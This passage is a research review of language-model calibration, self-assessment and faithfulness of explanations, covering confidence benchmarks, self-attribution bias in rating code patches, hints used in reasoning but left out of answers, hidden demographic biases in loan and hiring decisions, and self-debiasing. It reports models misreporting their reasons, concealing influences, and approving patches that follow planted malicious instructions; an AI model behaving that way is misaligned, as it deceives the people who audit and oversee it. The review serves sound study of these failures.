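ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter were calculations and a quarter were spatial puzzles. Another quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known text, and the rest asked for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Random guessing at a stated 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

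The last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. These scores are calculated from the published accuracies.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
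| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained a lot by varying its confidence from question to question, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 would have done at least as well by stating the same confidence every time. The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, so it is a weak benchmark for people in general.

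Michael and colleagues report overconfidence on average, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four kinds of question. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the three models tested in both studies, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all scored worse than the guessing baseline on the 200 questions. The good results come from newer models, although Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also recent, did worst of all. The choice of questions also affects the results. A model can recognise without self-knowledge that it can't know the colour of a kiosk, and stating 25% confidence on such questions improves its discrimination. The models guessed right on these questions more than a quarter of the time, so stating 25% counted as underconfidence.

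### Confidence as a mark of the model

Results were much worse on a task with no visible signs of difficulty. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer: a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman or a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. The table gives accuracy and confidence for the version without background information, where guessing would score 33%. The correlations between confidence and correctness pool four versions of the task.

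| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

The least accurate model was the most confident. Each model's confidence stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a stated 88% was better evidence of which model was answering than of whether the answer was right.

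The correlations come from only three texts, each shown repeatedly, which Lee chose because their writing style suggests the wrong age. They therefore don't show that confidence is uninformative on ordinary questions. In the age-at-death task, by contrast, the prompt stated the margin of error, which indicated how easy each question was.

Stated confidence also depends on how the question is asked. DeepSeek V4 stated 88% confidence when it gave a single choice. When Lee asked it for percentages across all three writers, it spread them widely enough that its top choice could have averaged at most about 73%.

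Even when a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, it may reflect general knowledge of which questions are hard instead of self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve each problem in six benchmarks, yes or no. They then compared every pair of models on the problems where one said yes and the other said no. The model that said yes did only slightly better, and this advantage disappeared once they allowed for differences in overall accuracy.

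On factual questions, the models' answers fitted a shared scale of difficulty, with each model having its own threshold for saying yes. This would explain how confidence can separate easy questions from hard ones even though its overall level depends mainly on which model is answering. It also agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that answers about AI agents in general predicted behaviour as well as self-reports did. Mathematics looked like an exception, but there the reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before stating their confidence. Yes-or-no answers don't record degrees of confidence, so the design could have missed a modest amount of self-knowledge.

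### Higher ratings for the model's own output

Whether an answer is right doesn't depend on who gave it, so researchers can use matched prompts to test whether the source affects a model's stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's turn of a chat and asked six open models how likely it was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so most of the answers were wrong.

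Average confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn than in the user's. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. Only one option can be right, so confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn, and between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's own turn, depending on how the researchers asked.

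Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This improved calibration in their tests, mainly by lowering stated confidence. It could therefore worsen calibration for a model that is already underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on the 200 questions.

Models also rate their own actions leniently, as in the phishing example earlier. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found the same bias when models rated patches (changes to program code). In one test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its score for telling working patches from faulty ones fell from 0.99 to 0.89, because its ratings rose mostly for the faulty ones.

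Explicitly telling a model that it had written a patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias in ratings came from the patch's position in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had written the patch. These experiments don't test whether the bias makes a model more likely to take a risky action.

### Confidence shown in choices

A model can state a confidence percentage by imitating how confident people sound. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided stated percentages by adapting a method from animal research, in which an animal can skip a trial when it is unsure. A model first takes a test, which shows what it can answer unaided. It then sees how a teammate did on similar questions. Finally, it goes through the test questions again and either answers each one or delegates it to the teammate, aiming to get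 as many right as possible between them.

If a model can detect its own uncertainty, it should delegate the questions it got wrong before. Ackerman measured the correlation between the 17 models' choices to delegate and their earlier results, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and question length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3. Choices correlated more strongly, at up to nearly 0.5, with how evenly a model had spread its probability over the answer options, a more direct sign of uncertainty. Newer models generally did better.

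Visible signs of difficulty often affected delegation as much as the model's own uncertainty did, and they could be misleading. Several models delegated more when a question called for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Ackerman's controls also do not rule out the shared scale of difficulty that Moran and Whiting describe. A model could delegate the right questions by using general information about what language models find hard, without any information specific to itself.

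A model can tell which questions it is more likely to get right and still answer too many itself, because it sets the bar for answering too low. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, in which a model either answers a question or delegates it to a teammate, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate together got more questions right than the better of the two would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

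Choices are also an imperfect measure of confidence. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that could either answer a question themselves or use an expert's answer for a score deduction. All seven used the expert more often when they were less confident. When the deduction was so large that a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer of their own, no level of confidence could justify using the expert, but the models still did so in 21% to 94% of cases. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed how often they used the expert by less than 6 percentage points, although their confidence implied an increase of 42 to 72 points.

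Incidental wording also affects whether models delegate. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports that replacing confident language in the prompt with doubtful language raised delegation by a median of 20.6 percentage points across 18 experiments. Whether a model changed its decision on a question was only weakly related to whether it could answer that question unaided.

In a separate experiment, You and colleagues used a simple rule, instead of the models themselves, to choose between each model's answer and the expert's. This raised the average score by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. However, on these trivia questions, the rule did no better using the model's stated confidence in each answer than using a single figure for the model's overall accuracy.

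### Possible causes in training

Developers first train models to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The later stages appear to worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after these stages, using the probabilities the models assign to the answer options. The later training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. Putting the questions in chat format added another 0.03. The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, whose ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

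One proposed explanation is that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right, so the language model learns to sound sure. Michael and colleagues suggest that this preference for confidence may start with the people whose judgements developers use in training. Another proposal is that training towards a single preferred answer concentrates the model's probability on one option, leaving too little for alternatives that could also be right.

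These proposals are plausible, but comparing models before and after training can't separate their effects, because the later stages change many things at once. The proposals also don't explain everything. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 before the later training and 0.61 after it. Both figures are high because most of the options they asked about were wrong, but the stated percentages were clearly poor even before the later training. Imitation of people may contribute. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence figures from models without reasoning training were multiples of 5%, which people also favour.

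Later training does not always make models overconfident. Lee found a calibration gap of 60 points for GPT-4o and 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released about two years later. Ackerman found that OpenAI's earlier models almost always leaned towards answering questions they could have delegated, while other developers' models varied. Training choices may therefore also affect how confident a model must be before it answers.

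### Admitting overconfidence and lowering the numbers

A model can say "I tend to be overconfident" and then state 96% confidence in its next answer. It can repeat the first statement, a general claim, from its training text. A model could accurately admit to most biases and keep behaving the same way without contradicting itself, but if it accepted and applied an admission of overconfidence, it would have to lower its stated confidence.

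None of these studies asked models how overconfident they are in general and compared the answers with their calibration gaps. The nearest evidence comes from Lee, who told the models who had written each text and asked them to explain their original guesses. DeepSeek V4 used words such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, and in the passages Lee read, it applied them to its own reasoning. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models. It could not use these explanations to improve its guesses, because it wrote them afterwards and nothing carried over to the next conversation. The result shows only that a model can fluently criticise its own reasoning and still be poorly calibrated.

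Lower stated confidence doesn't prove self-knowledge either. If the overconfident model in the worked example subtracted 14 points from every figure, its calibration gap would disappear and its Brier score would improve from 0.159 to 0.140. Its discrimination would stay at 0.84 because the order of the answers would not change. To reach a Brier score of 0.101, it would have to leave its 96% figure almost unchanged and greatly lower its 80% figure. Subtracting 14 points would also worsen o3's calibration on reading comprehension, where it was already underconfident by 22 points.

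Developers can also change a model's stated confidence without telling the model anything true about itself. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own thinking, describes a system prompt that tells models they are good at such monitoring. With this prompt, the uncertainty the models expressed matched their internal uncertainty better.

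## Explanations that leave out what changed the answer

A model can state well-calibrated confidence in an answer and still be wrong about why it gave that answer. Researchers test explanations by changing one feature of the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the explanation cites that feature. This test detects omissions, but it doesn't detect when an explanation cites something that had no effect, as the film viewers did when they blamed the noise of a power saw for their ratings.

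### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the prompt included worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). On a new question, the model generated reasoning that supported (A) on its merits without mentioning the pattern.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, extended the test to nine cues, mostly on versions of GPT-3.5. They read 1,040 replies that had followed a cue, and for most cues, no reply mentioned it. The exceptions were an answer suggested by the user, mentioned in at most 4% of cases, and a flawed argument in the prompt, mentioned in at most 14%. A model can pick the cued answer by chance, so for most cues the researchers subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer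 without the cue.

GPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering, adding six kinds of hint to exam questions. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

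Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models with 498 questions. Some hints gave a Stanford professor's opinion or an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and others were presented as coming from a stolen answer key. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the model had been updated or the scoring was more generous.

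The scoring method alone can greatly change the result. Across the same 10,276 replies, the models were counted as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of cases when a judge model had to find that their reasoning depended on it, and in 82.6% when certain key phrases were enough. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in about half the cases the judge did not find that their reasoning relied on the opinion.

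### Searching for biases that nobody planted

Researchers who use a hint know which influence to look for, but in real decisions about jobs or loans they have to find the influences first. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. A language model reads 30 sample applications, without seeing the tested model's replies, and proposes features that might affect decisions, such as gender or a formal writing style. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less.

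A third model checks that nothing else relevant has changed. This check removed 42% of the proposed features. Résumé length failed, for example, because the longer versions also contained more achievements. The researchers also drop any feature that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary replies, because a feature cited that often is not hidden.

The tested model then decides on both versions of each application. Let b be the number of applications approved only with the feature, and c the number approved only without it. Pairs with the same decision on both versions tell the researchers nothing about direction, so McNemar's test ignores them. If the feature has no effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. A standard form of the test measures the imbalance:

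χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Because the researchers test many features, they divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of features tested. With 50 features, each needs a p-value below 0.001. A feature counts as an unverbalised bias only if its effect is significant and the model cites it in its explanations for no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. Dismissing a feature as irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating it from the application does not.

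The table shows the calculation with invented counts for 1,000 pairs per feature.

| Added sentence | b | c | Change in approvals | χ² | p | Cited in flipped pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 80 | 40 | +4 points | 13.3 | 0.0003 | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | Unverbalised bias |
| Hobby | 65 | 55 | +1 point | 0.8 | 0.36 | 6 of 120 (5%) | No detectable effect |
| Savings | 100 | 20 | +8 points | 53.3 | below 0.0001 | 90 of 120 (75%) | Real effect, but cited |

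The hobby sentence shows why the statistical test is needed. After it was added, 120 decisions changed and the explanations almost never cited it, yet there is no good evidence that it influenced any decision.

To check that the method works, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either openly or in secret. The method found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It uses a model to judge whether an explanation cites a feature, and this model agreed with two human readers in 84% of cases. When they disagreed, the model more often counted a feature as cited when the readers did not, so the method probably missed some hidden biases.

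### Why one flipped decision is weak evidence

In one example from the study, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. It rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. It approved the other, judging that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion as a factor.

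Two identical applications could have produced the same contrast. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers varied between runs, and each version of an application got only one reply. If a model approves an application with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for a borderline application with p = 0.5 and 18% when p = 0.9. A model that reasons before deciding will usually write a justification that supports its decision, so the opposite descriptions of the same debt ratio could also result from chance.

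Across the whole set of applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. This is evidence of a religious bias, since the imbalance is very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.000001). The model cited religion in 12.4% of the replies where the decision flipped.

Random flips also affect how to interpret that 12.4%. In the invented religion example, 40 flips in one direction are matched by 40 in the other. If the sentence can only help applicants, it accounts for about 40 of the 120 flips. A model that cited religion exactly when it made the difference would cite it in only 33% of flipped pairs. A citation rate of 12.5% is still low, but it should be compared with 33% rather than 100%.

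The published effect sizes and p-values allow a rough version of this calculation for real cases. When Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applicants described as belonging to an ethnic majority or minority, about 150 of 1,490 decisions flipped, roughly 120 in favour of the minority version and 30 against. On the same assumption, a candid model would have cited ethnicity in about 60% of the flipped pairs. Claude cited it in 1.7%, which is strong evidence of omission. The evidence is less clear for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured women in university admissions. A candid model would have cited gender in only about 27% of the flipped pairs, and Gemini cited it in 10.9%. The 30% threshold would therefore have labelled even a fully candid model as hiding this bias.

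Researchers can measure random variation directly by rerunning identical prompts. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) did this for three sets of moral and social choices. Repeating the prompts unchanged shifted the results by an average of 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, while adding an influence shifted them by 12.3 to 17.7 points. Effects that large are easy to distinguish from random variation. Arcuschin and colleagues found biases that averaged only 3.4 points, so they needed hundreds of pairs to establish each one.

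Close decisions are also easier to influence. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how one line of pushback from a user changes a model's answer, comparing each case with a control with the line deleted. Across about 760,000 runs, the effects were several times larger near the point where a model was undecided. To show that a feature influenced a particular decision, an auditor would need to run both versions many times and compare approval rates. The blinded answer described at the start of this reference needs the same repeated comparison, because a single one may differ from the original by chance.

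### What seven models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, all of which are now more than a year old. The table shows how many models had each kind of unverbalised bias.

| Decision | In favour of women | In favour of racial or ethnic minorities | Other features favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish fluency (1) |
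| Loans | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admissions | 3 | 4 | None |

The 52 significant results ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points, though many tested the same bias in different ways, such as by changing pronouns in one test and first names in another. Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority. Bai and colleagues had found the opposite tendency when GPT-4 divided roles between two people, but here the models judged one applicant at a time. The studies also used different models and jobs.

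Arcuschin and colleagues suggest overcorrection by safety training as a possible cause but did not test it. Whatever the cause, a model that predicted its own bias from textbook accounts of human discrimination would again get the direction wrong.

Most features not reported as hidden biases were excluded because the models cited them. In six of the models, 47% of the combinations of model, task and feature with no reported hidden bias were excluded because the model often cited the feature in ordinary replies, and 36% because it cited the feature when decisions flipped. The other 17% showed no significant effect. These figures don't prove that the citations were accurate, since the researchers never tested whether the features in the 47% group affected decisions. Still, an explanation that mentions income, experience and qualifications is informative even though it is incomplete.

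The models' explanations mentioned some of the largest effects. In one test, living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 points, and the explanations cited location in every case where the decision flipped. The effects that the explanations left out were all 6 points or smaller. An auditor who reads explanations may therefore learn about many of the main influences on a decision but miss small, systematic preferences that add up over thousands of applicants.

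A model's explanations may mention a feature in one task and omit it in another. In a hiring test, good English raised approvals by 21.5 points, and 79% of the model's explanations mentioned it. In loan decisions, good English raised Gemma 3 12B's approvals by 3.5 points, and the model's explanations mentioned it in 1% of flipped cases.

Models also differ in how often they mention the same feature. In one admissions test, Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race in 67.5% of ordinary replies, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The method found no unverbalised biases in Grok's admissions decisions, but it excluded most features before measuring their effects, so the result reflects Grok's openness at least as much as its fairness.

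### What an omission means

Researchers disagree about how to interpret omissions. The model may have no usable information about what changed its answer, or it may have learned not to mention some influences. It may also omit an influence because it doesn't treat that influence as a reason.

If models cannot detect what changed their answers, they resemble the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. This explanation is most plausible for biases acquired in training. Suppose that an applicant's ethnicity slightly affects how the model assesses the trustworthiness of a stated income. The model would then describe the income as strong or suspicious, and its reasoning would not show why. In one pair of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 treated a janitor's stated income of $156,564 as a possible sign of fraud when the applicant was white, and as a strength when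 he was African American.

A comparison of two related models gives this view some support. Chua and Evans had found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason, with a standard model built on the same base. On loan decisions, each had three unverbalised biases, and for both models the method excluded 97% of significant features because the model cited them. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a learned bias is harder to put into words than a planted cue, which is explicit text that a model can point to. Three biases per model is too few to show that training in reasoning makes no difference.

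Bias can also affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning text. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, scored bias in the reasoning and the answers of five models on questions about social groups. The correlation between the two scores was below 0.6 in most cases. Someone who checked only the reasoning would therefore miss some biased answers, though the reasoning scores came from imperfect automatic methods.

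Failure to notice a planted hint is a poor explanation for many of the answers that leave it out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined the reasoning trace and the final answer separately in 10,506 replies that had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of replies, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used such words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

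Young proposes that this is an effect of training, not deliberate deception. If training rewards only a correct final answer, a model may learn to use a hint in its working and leave it out of the answer. But the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search accepted common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". These can appear for unrelated reasons, and are more likely to turn up in a long trace than in a short answer. Answers also usually summarise reasoning, so some loss of detail is normal.

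In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason into the model's reasoning trace. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, a list that almost always includes Einstein. They then added a thought about avoiding Einstein, justified either by hatred of humans or by a milder reason, such as pseudoscientific groups misusing his name. The model left him out of most replies, and the researchers then asked it why.

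| | Gave the hateful reason | Gave the milder reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The other explanations were often plausible but unrelated, such as a wish to include more fields of science. If models simply could not identify the cause, they should omit it about as often whether or not it was offensive. The large difference suggests that they have learned not to present objectionable reasons as their own.

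The rates may understate how often models disclosed the reason, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question even when the expected name was still on the list. The name was still there in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's replies with the milder reasons. Counting only the replies that left it out could raise the model's disclosure rate from 35% to about 63%. A model might also treat a sudden statement of hatred as an error in its reasoning instead of a reason to defend.

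An instruction can also stop a model from mentioning an influence without removing the influence. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican. It mentioned this role in 18% to 89% of the relevant replies, depending on the version. When they told it to keep the role secret, it never mentioned the role, but the role affected its answers at least as much. Telling a model to ignore race or gender could accidentally stop it from mentioning them while they still affect its answers.

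Finally, a model may leave out a feature because it does not treat the feature as a reason. People often explain a decision by giving the grounds that justify it, not every cause that contributed. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Even if background should be irrelevant to lending, it may have affected the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues treat these cases inconsistently. Their definition counts a dismissal as a citation, but they later describe the exclusion of Grok's dismissals as a filter error. The choice matters because a model that mentions an applicant's ethnicity only to call it irrelevant could still treat them unfairly.

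Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text cannot describe everything in a model's computation, so leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily false. They sampled many explanations for each question to see whether the hint would eventually appear. Gemma 3 4B mentioned a hint from a professor at least once in 16 attempts on about 90% of questions, while the two small Llama models did so on fewer than 50%. Hints in metadata or marked by black squares rarely appeared in any of the small models' explanations, even with repeated sampling.

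A model can reach the 90% figure even if a user who reads one explanation would usually not see the hint mentioned. If each attempt has the same chance q of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With 16 attempts, this reaches 90% when q is only about 13%. The result does show that this model could mention the professor, which is evidence against complete ignorance in the case of that hint.

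Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether reasoning that omits a hint still carries its influence. They took reasoning written with the hint, c(h), and placed it after the original question x, from which they had removed the hint. They then compared the probability p of the hinted answer with its probability after the original reasoning c:

indirect effect = p(x, c(h)) − p(x, c)

For the professor's hint, the effect was clearly above zero in all three small models, so the reasoning helped produce the answer and was not just added afterwards. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning text helps produce the answer but is not a faithful explanation of the computation. Omitting the hint is still not harmless, because the hint can lead the model to argue for the hinted answer on other grounds, which is the behaviour that Turpin and colleagues first reported.

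Why a model leaves an influence out of its explanation probably depends on the influence. Models often mention planted hints in their traces, so habit or selective reporting could explain many of those omissions. For small preferences between social groups, it remains plausible that the model has no information about the influence, but the cite-or-omit test can't confirm this. Training a model to name what it relied on could correct a habit of omission. If the model is reporting only its reasons, it could help to ask what would have changed the decision instead of what justified it. If the model has no information about the influence, neither method will help, and an auditor has to find the bias by comparing decisions.

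## Telling a model to correct its own bias

A user who suspects that a model is biased can tell it to correct itself, which researchers call self-debiasing. If it worked, this would be the easiest remedy. It also tests the model's self-knowledge, since a model that could identify what had influenced its answer, and by how much, could remove that influence.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model sees an irrelevant figure of $120,000 and then recommends a salary of $90,000. The user points out that the figure may have influenced the recommendation and asks the model to reconsider.

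| | New explanation | Same explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New salary | Admits the influence and recommends $80,000 | Recommends $80,000 for the reasons it gave before |
| Same salary | Admits the influence and still recommends $90,000 | Stands by both the salary and the reasons |

Users are most likely to be misled when the model admits a bias but does not change the salary, because they may assume that it has acted on the admission. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. When researchers raised a probability in a decision about deployment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in 92% to 97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. That experiment was not about bias, and a higher probability need not always change a decision.

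*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compared the explanations that five small models gave when judging with labels visible and when judging blind. The explanations differed greatly even when the verdict was the same. Some of the difference is probably ordinary rewording, because in three of the models at most 10% of the language conformed to the label.

A new salary doesn't prove that the model has corrected its bias, either. That depends on the blinded answer, which is what the model would have recommended had it never seen the $120,000. Let b be the blinded answer, d the answer with the biasing figure and c the answer after the request to reconsider. The share of the bias that remains is

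r = (c − b) / (d − b)

If a model first suggests a salary of $90,000 and its blinded answer is $80,000, a revised salary of $85,000 gives r = 0.5, so half the bias is gone. A revised salary of $80,000 gives r = 0, so all of it is gone. At $72,000, r is −0.8, and the model is almost as far off in the other direction. If the blinded answer was also $90,000, there was no bias to correct, and any change adds an error. The conversation alone may not show which of these happened.

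### Instructions compared with blinded answers

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor made this comparison for 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" always favoured the person concerned. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, which made 520 prompts. A further version of each decision left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they".

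Christian and Mazor built the prompts from templates because the published set they started from had many accidental differences between prompts. Just 9% of the prompt groups meant to differ only by race did. For example, the set described a 60-year-old female military recruit as "elderly" when she was white and "young" when she was Black.

They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1, both answering in one word without reasoning first. For each prompt, they recorded the log-odds of a "yes":

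L = ln [P(yes) / P(no)]

The unit is the logit. Zero means both answers are equally likely, +1 means a 73% chance of "yes", and −1 means 27%. The table gives the average distance between each model's answers and its blinded answers, ignoring direction.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
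| Consider only a redacted version, shown later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Answer as if you didn't know race and gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blinded ones. The instruction to estimate the blinded answer directly moved them furthest.

The effect of these distances on a decision depends on the model's starting probability. A shift of 3.85 logits raises a probability of 50% to 98%, but raises 99.3% only to 99.99%, so the averages don't show how many decisions were reversed. Some probably were, since asking the models to answer as if unaware made "yes" much more likely in cases where the blinded answer was "no".

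The same instructions looked reasonably successful by the usual test of fairness, because they reduced the average differences between groups, though they did not remove them. Both models still favoured Black people under the three simple instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of those three.

Invented numbers show how group differences can shrink while individual answers get worse. All are in logits.

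| | Blinded | Woman, before | Man, before | Woman, after | Man, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Case B | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

Before the instruction, women score 1 logit higher than men, and every answer is 0.5 logits from the blinded answer. Afterwards the gap is zero, so an audit that compared only the groups would report complete success, but every answer is now 3 logits from the blinded answer. In case B, the chance of approval is 27% when the model is blinded and 88% after the instruction.

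Qwen's answers became more favourable on average under all three simple instructions, and so did GPT-4.1's when it was told to ignore race and gender. Some preferences also reversed, which group averages can hide. On the scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits by default and women by 1.95 when asked to answer as if unaware. Qwen favoured women by 0.22 by default and men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

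The two measures differ most clearly in the redaction test. Christian and Mazor asked the model to rewrite the case without race or gender, supplied a correct rewrite as though the model had written it, and told the model to judge only that text. The researchers could no longer detect an effect of race or gender on the answers, but the average distance from the blinded answers was nearly double the default for GPT-4.1 and nearly triple for Qwen.

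The blinded prompts did not include a debiasing instruction, so part of the extra distance may come from the instruction's wording or, in the redaction test, from the longer conversation. A prompt that mentions discrimination might make a model more lenient even towards an applicant whose race and gender are unstated. A control that added the instructions to the blinded prompts would show how much of the movement depends on knowing who the person is. The practical result would be the same, since the instructions did not produce the decisions that the models make when blind.

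Both models are old, but newer ones also seem to overcorrect slightly. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely an outcome was, either before telling them what had happened or after telling them and instructing them to set it aside. People typically give higher probabilities once they know the outcome. With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower probabilities than when they did not know the outcome. The average drop was small, with lower bounds of between 0.3 and 2.4 percentage points. Without the instruction, Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher. Jhang did not plan the test for a drop in advance and does not identify what caused the drop, which could be the wording of the question.

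### Siding with the user

Christian and Mazor also tested sycophancy, using 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about when to wash the dishes. Every prompt contained both sides' accounts in full and asked whom the model would side with. Prompts about the same dispute differed only in which account was labelled as the user's and which came first. They measured bias as the model's support for a party when that party is the user, minus its support for the same party when the user is the opponent.

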